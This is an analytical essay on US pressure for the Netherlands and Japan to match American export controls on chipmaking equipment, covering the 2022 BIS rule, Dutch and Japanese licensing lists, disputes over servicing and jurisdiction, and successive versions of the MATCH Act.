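# Should the Netherlands and Japan match US export controls on chipmaking equipment?

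## Why the United States sought Dutch and Japanese controls, 2022–2023

Export controls on chipmaking equipment require firms to get a government licence before selling certain machines abroad. On 7 October 2022 the United States began to require such licences for much of the machinery that China needs to make advanced chips, including those for artificial intelligence, and announced that it would refuse most applications. The rule restricted American equipment makers much more than their Dutch and Japanese rivals. The United States has since pressed the Netherlands and Japan to match its controls, meaning to adopt limits with the same practical effect on machines, customers and servicing (repairs, spare parts, calibration and software updates for machines a factory already has).

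### The machines and their makers

A chip factory builds circuits on a silicon wafer layer by layer, and most layers go through similar steps. A deposition machine lays down a thin film. Another machine coats the film with resist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography scanner then shines light through a patterned plate, the photomask, onto the resist. Developing the resist uncovers part of the film, which an etching machine removes. Inspection machines look for defects and check that the new layer is aligned with the one below. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times.

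| Step | Leading firms |
| --- | --- |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon and Canon (Japan) |
| Resist coating and developing | Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Deposition | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan); ASM International (Netherlands) |
| Etching | Lam Research and Applied Materials (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA (US) |

Dutch and Japanese firms together held more than 99% of the world market for lithography scanners and steppers in 2019, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. US firms were the dominant or only suppliers of several kinds of deposition, etching and process control equipment.

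The dispute is mainly about DUV immersion scanners, which print with deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres (nm) through a film of water. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which only ASML makes, print finer patterns with light of 13.5 nm. The Dutch government had stopped licensing EUV scanners for export to China in 2019, three years before the US rule. That left the older DUV machines, which chipmakers can use to make much finer patterns than a single exposure allows, through a technique called multiple patterning.

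The smallest half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) that a scanner can print is roughly k × λ ÷ NA. λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens handles, and k cannot go below 0.25 in one exposure. An immersion scanner has an NA of 1.35, so its smallest half-pitch is about 36 nm, which puts lines about 72 nm apart. Chips of the 7 nm generation (a trade name, not a measured length) need some lines only about 40 nm apart. The factory therefore prints every second line in one exposure and the lines between them in another, with extra etching or deposition steps. TSMC of Taiwan made its first 7 nm chips this way in 2018, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, later did the same. The method is slow and wasteful because each added exposure takes up scanner time and creates another chance of misalignment.

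International control lists did not account for repeated exposure. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree by consensus which civilian goods with military uses to control, covered scanners with a wavelength below 193 nm or a minimum feature size of 45 nm or less. This included EUV scanners but not immersion scanners. The Arrangement's formula for minimum feature size, which sets k at 0.35 and counts a single exposure, gives 50 nm for an immersion scanner.

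### The rule of 7 October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, set out the US rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). BIS gave China's military modernisation as the reason, and its examples included nuclear weapons design, missile simulation and surveillance. Besides controlling advanced chips and supercomputers, the rule restricted chipmaking in three ways.

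BIS put certain advanced machines on its control list under a new code, 3B090, and required a licence to send them to any buyer in China. By CSIS's count, this countrywide control covered 11 types of equipment, none of which had a foreign substitute.

For other goods, the licence requirement depended on the factory. An exporter needed a licence for any item under US jurisdiction if it knew that the item would help to develop or produce chips at a Chinese plant above a set technical level. The thresholds were logic chips at 16 or 14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors; DRAM (short-term memory) at 18 nm half-pitch or below; and NAND (storage memory) with 128 layers or more. SMIC's 14 nm plants therefore lost access to all American equipment, while its 28 nm plants could still buy general-purpose machines that were not on the new list.

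The third restriction required "US persons" (American citizens, residents and companies) to get a licence to ship, help to ship or service items for the same advanced plants, even if the items were wholly foreign. BIS adopted a presumption of denial for all three restrictions, meaning it would refuse applications unless there was a special reason to grant them. But it promised to judge applications case by case for factories in China whose owners are headquartered in the United States or in listed friendly countries.

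All of these restrictions applied to Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Moving production abroad would not have exempted them, because the limits on US persons also covered machines outside US jurisdiction. A Dutch or Japanese toolmaker had to keep its American staff away from advanced Chinese plants, but it could send other engineers and keep selling machines from its own factories, as long as those machines stayed outside US jurisdiction.

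### When a foreign machine falls under US law

Two rules decide whether US export controls apply to a machine made abroad. Under the first, the de minimis rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) divides the value of the controlled US parts in the machine by the value of the whole machine, and claims jurisdiction if the share exceeds a threshold. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets the threshold at 25% for most destinations, including China, and at 10% for embargoed countries.

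Suppose a Dutch firm sells a Chinese factory a machine for €50 million, of which €5 million is controlled US parts. The US share is 10%. Under a 25% threshold, those parts would not give the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) jurisdiction over the machine unless they were worth more than €12.5 million. Under a 0% threshold, BIS would have jurisdiction even if the machine contained only one controlled chip worth €50. The share can also understate how much of a machine is American, because BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* leave out parts that could go to the final destination without a licence.

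The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since set the threshold at zero for some chipmaking machines. One of these provisions, on lithography equipment for the most advanced chips, does not apply if the exporting country has put the same machine on its own control list. A government that matches the US control therefore exempts its exporters from this provision. Japan listed immersion scanners in July 2023, according to a BIS footnote.

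The foreign direct product rule depends on how a machine was made, not its share of American parts, so even a machine with no American components can fall under US law. BIS can claim jurisdiction over a foreign item that is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or that comes from a plant whose major equipment is such a product. Whether the item then needs a licence depends on what it is, who is buying it and how it will be used. In October 2022 BIS wrote new versions of the rule for advanced chips, supercomputers and 28 listed Chinese organisations. It did not add versions aimed at chipmaking machines until December 2024, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

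So for the first two years most Dutch and Japanese machines were beyond Washington's reach unless the Dutch and Japanese governments acted.

### The American toolmakers' case for matching

The companies estimated their losses within days. Applied Materials (2022) told investors on 12 October that the rule would cut sales in the current quarter by about $400 million, plus or minus $150 million. It expected sales of about $6.4 billion after the cut, so the loss was roughly 6% of what it would otherwise have sold. Lam Research's chief executive, Tim Archer, put the effect on 2023 revenue at $2 billion to $2.5 billion, according to TechNode's *Lam Research could lose 30% of revenue due to US chip restrictions* (2022). That headline is wrong, because 30% was China's share of Lam's revenue in one quarter. The expected loss was 11% to 13% of Lam's 2022 revenue, which its finance chief gave as $19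 billion on a call transcribed by MarketBeat. AJOT's *Chip industry braces for ‘heavy blow’ from China export curbs* reported that all three American firms had also begun or were preparing to pull staff out of Yangtze Memory Technologies, China's most advanced memory maker.

These figures measure the cost of the US rule itself. Matching controls by the allies would not have restored the lost sales, but the industry feared that foreign firms would make those sales instead. Its trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, wrote in *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR* (2023) that the rule would become "both ineffective and counterproductive" unless close allies soon imposed similar controls. It argued that foreign firms would supply China with the technology that Washington meant to withhold, so there would be no gain in security. Those firms would then spend the income on research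 and out-compete the American firms that had given it up.

The association also warned against relying on the foreign direct product rule to close the gap. The rule works only while foreign firms use American technology, software or equipment, and it gives them a reason to stop. The association wrote that some American content "can be replaced overnight", while other kinds would take many years to replace. It added that even firms the rule doesn't cover avoid American components, because they cannot be sure what the next rule will cover.

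CSIS gave the most detailed account of how rivals might replace American suppliers in China. Dutch and Japanese firms had mostly stayed out of the categories where Americans were strong, because a new product line would cost billions of dollars and win a small share of the market. With the Americans barred from China, the same investment could gain a monopoly there. CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace the missing US equipment alone, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. It published no calculation for either estimate, and a year or two seems short for a firm that must first develop the machine. That timeline is more plausible for Tokyo Electron, which already sold deposition and etching machines.

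By 2024 the Netherlands and Japan had adopted control lists of their own, but the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Semiconductor Manufacturing IFR* (2024) still called US companies "severely disadvantaged". It argued that allied lists now resembled the American one, but that allied governments had no equivalent of the US controls on particular factories and uses. A House committee later agreed that mismatched rules had let foreign toolmakers sell to some Chinese firms that US companies could not supply, according to ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*.

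This case for matching is strong for deposition, etching and inspection equipment, where American firms have foreign competitors or could soon face them. It has little bearing on scanners, because no American firm sells a DUV immersion scanner. A Dutch ban on them brings Applied Materials no orders and may reduce its sales, since a Chinese plant that cannot get scanners has less use for etchers. The argument for blocking scanner exports therefore has to rest on security. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours tighter controls, makes that argument, saying that Chinese chipmakers imported hundreds of DUV machines and used repeated exposure to produce advanced logic chips.

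The United States could also address the commercial complaint by loosening its own rule. In January 2023 the association asked BIS to license US sales for civilian uses wherever a comparable foreign substitute was available, if the allies would not adopt similar controls. Some of the rivals were Chinese. In its 2024 comments the association cited a market analysis in which local firms won 47% of the machinery tenders that Chinese contract chipmakers issued between January and August 2023. Dutch and Japanese controls cannot prevent Chinese toolmakers from making those sales, and may increase them.

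### The understanding of January 2023

The Biden administration consulted its allies before October 2022 but imposed its controls without them. According to CSIS, it did so because Chinese firms were buying equipment as fast as they could in anticipation of controls, and because it wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it refused to bear itself. It then wanted the Netherlands and Japan to promise that their firms would not sell replacements for the American machines (known as backfilling) and to limit exports of their own advanced lithography equipment.

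In January 2023 President Biden met separately with the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, and the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, then led talks in Washington with officials from both countries, which ended on 27 January. That day Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the three governments had agreed to extend some of the October controls to ASML, Nikon and Tokyo Electron. The governments planned no announcement, and putting the deal into law could take months. Swanson's *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access* (2023) gave a similar account in the New York Times, also citing unnamed sources.

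The governments said almost nothing in public. John Kirby, the White House national security spokesman, confirmed that the talks had covered the "safety and security of emerging technologies" and aid to Ukraine, but declined to say whether there was a deal on chip equipment, Fortune (2023) reported. Rutte told a press conference that the public would hear of any agreement in a "very limited way" because the subject was sensitive, according to Silicon UK's *Japan, Netherlands ‘Join US China Chip Sanctions’*. Neither The Hague nor Tokyo published any terms, probably because they feared Chinese retaliation, CSIS thought. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because details remained open.

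Sources with knowledge of the talks confirmed to CSIS that the understanding covered both advanced lithography and backfilling. CSIS itself guessed that the limits would extend down to immersion scanners, partly because two earlier American studies had named EUV and immersion scanners as the machines to withhold. The Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023 largely matched that guess.

Russia, a Wassenaar member, had made clear that it would veto changes to the group's control list, so the Netherlands and Japan each had to act under their own law. For the Netherlands, CSIS pointed to an article of the EU's export regulation that lets a member state control unlisted goods that could be used in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that carry them. CSIS thought BIS emphasized nuclear weapons in the October text partly to remind the Dutch cabinet of that power, which it could use without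 a vote in parliament. ASML, however, believed that parliament would have to pass new laws.

### Whether to match, and whether Washington may insist

The understanding left open two questions that participants in the later dispute often conflate. The first is whether the Netherlands and Japan should restrict the same machines, customers and servicing as the United States. The answer depends on what the machines let China build, how soon Chinese firms could replace them, and what the allies would lose in sales and through retaliation. The second is whether the United States may compel them to do so by claiming jurisdiction over machines that Dutch and Japanese firms build at home. That depends on sovereignty, law, and whether pressure produces better controls than negotiation does.

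A government can support aligning its export controls with those of the United States and still reject a US mandate to do so. The Netherlands sets its own limits on ASML's exports to China. The MATCH Act, a US bill, would give allies 150 days to align before American rules apply to their machines. In November 2026, the Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* also distinguishes diplomatic alignment from a US mandate, but it goes too far in stating that neither ally can control goods outside the Wassenaar list, since Japan did so with immersion scanners in 2023.

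## What the Netherlands and Japan restricted, 2023–2025

The Dutch and Japanese governments brought new licensing rules into force within eight months of the January 2023 understanding. Each government listed machines that firms need a licence to export, and neither list mentions China. The Netherlands extended its list in 2024 and again in 2025, both times after the United States extended its own controls.

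| Country | Published | In force | Machines | Legal basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | – | 2019 | EUV scanners (no licences for China) | Existing EU control list |
| Netherlands | 30 June 2023 | 1 September 2023 | Immersion scanners from the NXT:2000i on; three kinds of deposition machine | Ministerial regulation, under Article 9 of the EU dual-use regulation |
| Netherlands | 6 September 2024 | 7 September 2024 | NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i immersion scanners | Amendment |
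| Netherlands | 15 January 2025 | 1 April 2025 | Inspection and measuring machines; more deposition and cleaning machines | Amendment |
| Japan | 23 May 2023 | 23 July 2023 | 23 items in six categories | Ministerial ordinance, under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act |

### The first Dutch list

The Netherlands used existing export rules to keep EUV scanners out of China. The scanners' short wavelength puts them on the Wassenaar list, which the EU copies into Annex I of its dual-use regulation, the law on civilian goods with military uses. ASML therefore needed a licence to export them, and the government would not grant one for China. ASML's *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) dates the restriction to 2019. According to The Star's *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* (2024), the government acted under US pressure and never let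 ASML ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer.

Immersion scanners were not on any export control list when the foreign trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament on 8 March 2023 that she would control the "most advanced" of them, along with some deposition machines. Her letter, in the lower house's file on arms export policy (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2023), did not define "most advanced" or mention China. ASML had no definition either, and took the phrase to mean the NXT:2000i and later models. When an MP asked why the letter did not mention China, Schreinemacher replied that Dutch export control policy is country-neutral (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Eppink (JA21)*, 2023). She added that officials do consider the country of destination when they judge an application.

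The Staatscourant, the Dutch official gazette, published the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* on 30 June 2023. The rule describes machines by performance, without model names, and defines the scanners by two numbers.

The first is the minimum feature size, which must be 45 nm or less. Wassenaar uses the same limit, but the Dutch text sets k in the formula at 0.25 instead of 0.35, so an immersion scanner has a calculated size of about 36 nm and is controlled. Scanners that print through air are not covered, because their numerical aperture cannot exceed 1, which keeps their calculated size above 48 nm.

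The second number is overlay, which is how accurately a scanner aligns a new pattern with one it has already printed on the wafer. The 2023 rule covered machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or better. Overlay is a sensible measure of what a scanner can do in multiple patterning. If a factory wants lines 40 nm apart and prints every second line in a separate exposure, a 2 nm error in the second exposure makes the distances between lines alternate between 38 and 42 nm, and the chip may fail.

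ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) confirmed that the rule covered the NXT:2000i and later immersion systems. The three kinds of deposition machine listed matter more to ASM International, the other large Dutch toolmaker. One lays down the metals that set a transistor's switching voltage. The list also included pellicles (films that protect the photomask in an EUV scanner), the machines that make them, and software, technology and specially designed parts for all the listed equipment.

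The ministry expected 24 licence applications at the start and then 20 a year. That is few for a rule that covers every shipment outside the EU, so a single licence probably covers many machines. Dutch law allows "global" licences for buyers in several countries, according to *Het Nederlandse exportcontrolebeleid in 2024*, the Dutch government's annual report on export controls.

A licence did not guarantee delivery, because the regulation lets the minister withdraw one for false information, broken conditions, or reasons of foreign and security policy. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), issued on 1 January, disclosed that the government had recently withdrawn part of a licence for 2023 shipments of NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i scanners. ASML said this affected a small number of customers in China, but did not say which ground applied. The Star reported that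 ASML also warned Chinese customers not to expect the NXT:2000i or later models from 2024 on.

### Two scanners return to Dutch licensing

In October 2023 the United States restricted two older ASML scanners that the Dutch list did not restrict, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. It claimed jurisdiction because the machines contain some American parts. ASML said the restriction applied only to a limited number of advanced factories. The company now had to deal with two licensing authorities, and members of the Dutch parliament asked what the American rule meant for Dutch sovereignty.

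In September 2024, the Netherlands regained authority over export licenses for these machines by adding them to its own control list, which qualified it for the US exemption for countries with matching controls. The amendment, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), added immersion scanners with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm, and took effect the day after publication. In its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), ASML said the models affected were the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, and that it would now apply for licenses to the Dutch government instead of the US government. ASML called this a technical change and did not change its financial outlook.

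That description was fair for ASML, but the Dutch rule was legally broader than the US rule it displaced. An NXT:1980i bound for an older Chinese factory outside the US restriction had previously needed no licence. Now it needed a Dutch one, as did the same machine bound for Taiwan or the United States. In return, the Dutch government could approve sales that the US government might have refused. The Netherlands therefore regained its authority over these scanners by adopting a control that the US government wanted.

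Reinette Klever, who had succeeded Schreinemacher, presented the decision as her own. In the Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), she cited security risks that had grown as technology advanced. Two days before the announcement, MPs asked whether the government wanted to restrict ASML's exports to China. Klever answered no in October, saying that the measure controls exports and does not restrict them, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Kamminga en Martens-America (beiden VVD)* (2024). Her answer is correct about the text of the rule, but it does not help predict how many machines the government will let through.

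### Inspection machines and the move to the EU list

On 2 December 2024, the United States added measuring equipment, software and more Chinese factory locations to its controls. According to the electronics news site Evertiq, ASML said a similar Dutch security assessment could also affect its scanner exports to those locations. The Dutch government followed faster this time, publishing the *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) in the Staatscourant six weeks after the US change. The regulation, in force from 1 April, followed the US rule on types of equipment but did not name any factories.

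The new entries cover machines that find defects of 21 nm or smaller on patterned wafers, and machines that measure alignment to within 0.5 nm. The inspection threshold includes machines well behind the state of the art, since leading factories now look for defects below 10 nm (van Gerven, *Metrology equipment to be added to Dutch export restriction list*, 2025). The amendment also added several deposition and cleaning machines, software that optimises photomasks for DUV lithography, and any equipment that lets a listed scanner process at least 1% more wafers an hour. ASML expected no effect on its business, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Netherlands to expand export controls on semiconductor equipment* (2025).

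The European Commission added immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.50 nm or better, along with the three original kinds of deposition machine, to Annex I, the EU's control list. The Netherlands therefore removed them from its national list in November 2025, in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025). The NXT:1970i, the NXT:1980i and the inspection machines stayed under national control. Immersion scanners with an overlay worse than 2.40 nm were still on neither list.

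### Japan's 23 items

Japan introduced its restrictions in one step, by amending an existing ministerial ordinance that specifies which goods and technologies need a licence. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which licenses exports, published a draft on 31 March 2023 and took comments until 29 April, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune. METI issued the final text on 23 May, and the change took effect on 23 July.

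The IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* counts 11 deposition machines among the 23 items. Four other items concern lithography, three etching, three cleaning, one annealing (heat treatment) and one inspection. Japan's list was much broader than the Dutch list of the same summer, which had no etching, cleaning or inspection machines. Japanese toolmakers also make equipment for more steps of chipmaking than Dutch ones do.

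Japanese exporters need permission from METI for each sale to China, but can use a simpler procedure for 42 countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, as Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) reported. Japanese law also has bulk licences, which cover a range of transactions. An exporter can apply for one if it has a well-established internal export control system, according to Hogan Lovells' *Japan's new chip equipment export rules take effect*.

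METI cited international peace and security as its reason for the controls, according to Baker McKenzie's *Japanese government imposes additional controls on semiconductor-related items*, and the ordinance names no target country. CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, a translation of the METI documents, also says the controls apply to all destinations, contrary to press reports that they were aimed at China.

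Few outsiders accepted that as a full explanation. According to the Jiji headline, the ministry had exports to China in mind. Deloitte's *Japan Enacts New Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Technology* (2023) described the rules as not country-specific, but resulting from talks with the United States and the Netherlands about further restricting exports to China.

Both descriptions are accurate. The ordinance lists machines for all destinations, but the licensing procedure differs by country, so METI could treat China differently without naming it. Japan probably also preferred this form because a rule that named China would have been harder to defend to Beijing. China still announced its own curbs on two chipmaking metals that summer.

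### Controls outside the Wassenaar list

The legal basis of the 2023 rules shows that CSIS was wrong about machines when it claimed in *New Momentum, Old Problems* that neither the Netherlands nor Japan can control goods outside the Wassenaar list. If the claim were correct, much of what Washington asks of the two countries would be legally impossible.

The Dutch case is the clearest, since the full title of the Staatscourant regulation describes the equipment it covers as not named in Annex I. The minister relied on Article 9 of the EU dual-use regulation, which allows a member state to require a licence for unlisted dual-use goods, or ban their export, for reasons of public security or human rights. In her letter of March 2023, Schreinemacher had said that she preferred a Wassenaar control, because a multilateral measure is more effective, and promised to propose one. But Russia could block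 the proposal, so she would set up a national list in parallel.

Schreinemacher could impose the control by ministerial regulation, without a new act of parliament, although ASML had earlier believed an act would be necessary. The regulation appeared less than four months after the letter. The government had to notify the European Commission and the other member states, and those states could then adopt the same control. Schreinemacher doubted that many would do so soon, because few have firms that make such machines.

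Japan's ordinance supports the same conclusion. It covered immersion scanners, which the Wassenaar formula left out, and took effect less than four months after METI's draft. This also weakens a second claim by CSIS, that an agreement among a few countries on DUV equipment would need slow and burdensome legislation in the Netherlands and Japan. Neither country needed such legislation to write its national list, though a treaty or a new kind of control might require it.

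The law still limits what the Netherlands can match. Article 9 requires a reason of public security or human rights, so the minister could not use it merely to protect American firms from Dutch competition. It also works through lists of goods. For unlisted goods, the government has what it calls a catch-all power to require a licence for a particular transaction, but only in cases involving weapons of mass destruction, military use in a country under an arms embargo, or repression and serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. Making 14 nm chips is enough to trigger the American rule, but it does not by itself mean that a Chinese factory meets any of the Dutch conditions.

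### How closely the rules match

For the machines they list, the Dutch and Japanese licence requirements cover more countries than the American countrywide control on China. The Dutch rule covers all destinations outside the EU, and the Japanese rule covers every country. But an American firm needs a licence to sell any item, even a general-purpose machine, to a Chinese factory above the technical thresholds. A Dutch or Japanese rival can send the same factory an unlisted machine without a licence, provided that the machine is outside US jurisdiction. The new lists narrowed this advantage but did not remove it, so that part of the American toolmakers' complaint was justified.

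Licensing policy is harder to compare. The United States announced a presumption of denial for licence applications. The Dutch government judges each application on its merits, and Schreinemacher defended this to parliament by arguing that the risk differs between transactions with the same country. The Dutch criteria date from a cabinet decision of December 2020, almost two years before the American rule, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2022). They are meant to prevent unwanted uses such as military ones, avoid strategic dependence, and preserve Dutch technological leadership. Japan requires individual permission for exports to China, but its order contains no presumption of denial.

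Case-by-case licensing can still end in refusal every time, as it did with EUV scanners. For the best immersion scanners, the withdrawn licence and ASML's warning to its Chinese customers suggest a policy close to denial from 2024. There is less evidence about the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Klever declined to disclose how many licences for parts of machines in China were in force, so outsiders cannot calculate an approval rate. A presumption of denial mainly adds predictability, because under case-by-case licensing a Dutch minister could become more lenient or stricter without changing the regulation.

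The Netherlands controls servicing by requiring licences for what engineers need to do it. Klever told parliament in October 2024 that specially designed parts, software and technology for the best scanners had needed licences since September 2023, and those for the older models since September 2024 (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)*, 2024). She would not confirm a press report that the government planned to let ASML's licences for spare parts lapse. Japan's order also covers programs and technology for the listed machines, so it controls at least software updates.

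These controls depend on the type of machine, whereas the American ones depend on the factory using it. A specially designed part for an NXT:2000i needs a Dutch licence even if the scanner is used to make less advanced chips. Repairs to an unlisted Dutch machine need no licence, even in China's most advanced plant. Washington's later demands on servicing were largely about this difference.

The widest gap is that US citizens and residents need a licence to support advanced Chinese factories, even when every machine and part is foreign, while neither the Dutch regulation nor the Japanese ordinance has such a rule for its country's nationals. The Netherlands has some indirect control, because staff from the Netherlands always help to set up and adjust these machines, and Schreinemacher said that this requires export licences. But the regulation does not forbid a Dutch engineer from working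 for a Chinese chipmaker if the engineer transfers no controlled software or technology.

The allies were sometimes stricter than the United States. Dassen, the MP who questioned Klever, complained that American firms could still sell advanced etching machines to China after Washington pressed the Dutch to stop EUV exports. He said the United States restricted those machines in October 2022 only after Dutch companies had asked for equal treatment. Klever would not discuss the talks. Dassen had a point about the timing, at least, because the Dutch had refused to license EUV scanners three years before the United States introduced the rule it then asked them to match.

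## The fight over servicing and US jurisdiction, 2024–2026

Dutch and Japanese export lists mainly limit new sales. Chinese chipmakers had already imported hundreds of DUV machines, which need regular servicing by their manufacturers. In 2024 the United States began pressing both governments to stop that servicing at advanced plants, and threatened to claim jurisdiction over Dutch and Japanese machines if the two governments did not tighten their controls. The MATCH Act, which Congress was trying to attach to the annual defence bill in December 2026, would turn that threat into law and set a deadline.

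### What the engineers do

An immersion scanner loses accuracy unless engineers maintain it regularly. Parts of its laser wear out, ultraviolet light degrades its optics, and the stages that carry the wafer drift out of alignment. ASML's engineers replace worn parts, recalibrate the machine and update its software. Tokyo Electron's engineers do similar work on machines that coat wafers with resist and on etching machines, whose inner parts slowly erode in the reactive gas used for etching.

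Losing this help would hurt production of the most advanced chips first. Making them requires repeated exposures that leave little room for misalignment, and a drift that ruins a 7 nm chip may do little harm to a 28 nm one.

It is much harder to say how soon output would fall. A plant can stockpile spare parts, strip one machine to repair another, and hire engineers who used to work for the toolmaker. Parts for etching machines are probably easier to copy than a scanner's lenses or laser. Any single figure, such as the 12 to 18 months that some reports give, is therefore a rough guess.

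Two earlier withdrawals of American staff from Chinese memory makers had very different results. The United States blacklisted Fujian Jinhua, a new memory maker, in October 2018. American toolmakers pulled out their engineers, and the plant stalled within months, before reaching volume production. American firms also withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) after the October 2022 rule, but in 2026 CSIS still counted it as one of China's two dominant memory makers. YMTC already had working production lines and could still turn to Dutch and Japanese suppliers. A ban matched by the Netherlands and Japan would end that support, so YMTC's survival does not show that Chinese plants could cope with one.

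### The threat and the exemption of 2024

In April 2024 Reuters reported that Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, would press the Dutch government over ASML's servicing contracts in China. Estevez had said Washington was working with its allies to decide which servicing mattered. Washington wanted its allies to match the servicing limit it had imposed on Americans in October 2022.

In July Bloomberg reported that US officials had gone further, telling allies that the United States might use the foreign direct product rule if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced chip technology. The rule covers foreign goods made with American technology. The threat was credible because almost every modern machine contains chips designed or made with American tools, so a toolmaker could not escape the rule just by replacing its American parts.

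Japan was also under pressure from China. Bloomberg reported in September that Chinese officials had warned Japan of economic retaliation if it further restricted the sale and servicing of equipment, and that Toyota had told the Japanese government that China might cut off critical minerals.

BIS carried out part of its threat on 2 December 2024. One new version of the foreign direct product rule covered certain advanced machines sent to China from abroad, and another covered a wider range of equipment bound for listed Chinese companies and plants. BIS exempted exports from more than 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, but not from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel.

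The exemption let the Dutch and Japanese governments keep control of their own licensing, and ASML and Tokyo Electron did not have to deal with a second licensing authority for the machines concerned. The US avoided an open fight with the two governments whose cooperation it needed most, and the Netherlands added inspection machines to its own control list six weeks later. BIS gave up little, because it could withdraw the exemption by changing a list of countries.

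But the bargain left most of the servicing question open, because ASML and Tokyo Electron engineers could still repair unlisted machines in advanced Chinese plants. The Trump administration took up the same complaint. Bloomberg reported in February 2025 that US officials had met Dutch and Japanese counterparts to discuss stopping the two firms' engineers from servicing equipment in China.

### Four versions of the MATCH Act

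Members of Congress then tried to force a decision through legislation. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) on 2 April. Pete Ricketts, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) on 13 April. The Senate bill's co-sponsors include Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader.

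Baumgartner soon offered the House Foreign Affairs Committee a softer text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). In June he proposed adding a similar text to the defence bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, 20 April | Defence-bill amendment, 16 June |
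| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First review of machines and plants | 60 days | 60 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
| One possible extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days | 60 days |
| Policy on export licences | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Expiry | 5 years | None | 5 years | 5 years |

All periods run from the day the act becomes law. Many news reports still give the deadline as 150 days, which is right for the Senate bill and the first House bill but wrong for the two later House texts. Those texts set an ordinary deadline of 240 days, the most the first House bill would have given allies even with its extension.

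Extending the deadline from 150 to 240 days makes a practical difference. In 2023 the Dutch government took 177 days from announcing its first list to bringing it into force, and Japan took 114 days from publishing its draft. At that pace, the Netherlands would have missed a 150-day deadline even with a list it had already decided to adopt, but a government that wanted to match could probably write a list of machines within 240 days.

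### How the act would work

The following steps are those of the two later House texts, except where another version differs.

In an initial review, BIS and the State Department, working with the Defense and Energy Departments, would identify "key chokepoint" machines and the Chinese plants that warrant controls. A machine or component would qualify if it falls within the act's broad definition of US jurisdiction and no country of concern (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and possibly others) makes a comparable product in high volume.

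The Senate bill defines that test more precisely. Chinese output would have to meet 75% of demand in the countries of concern, and chipmakers elsewhere would have to be at least as willing to buy the Chinese machine as the market leader's. By that standard, China will not have a comparable scanner for a long time, even if its own factories start to accept Chinese-made ones.

Some machines are on the list whatever the review finds. The first House bill named all immersion scanners, regardless of overlay. The later texts refer to entries on the US control list and remove an overlay condition from one, which appears to have the same effect. They would therefore cover the oldest immersion scanners, which are on neither the Dutch nor the EU list.

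The plants include those that make advanced chips and any Chinese toolmaker's plant. They also include plants of SMIC, YMTC and the memory maker ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) if US controls on particular users or uses already restricted those companies on 1 January 2026. The April bills also covered Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong, and firms that merely had a joint venture or research agreement with a listed company. Baumgartner's later texts dropped those provisions.

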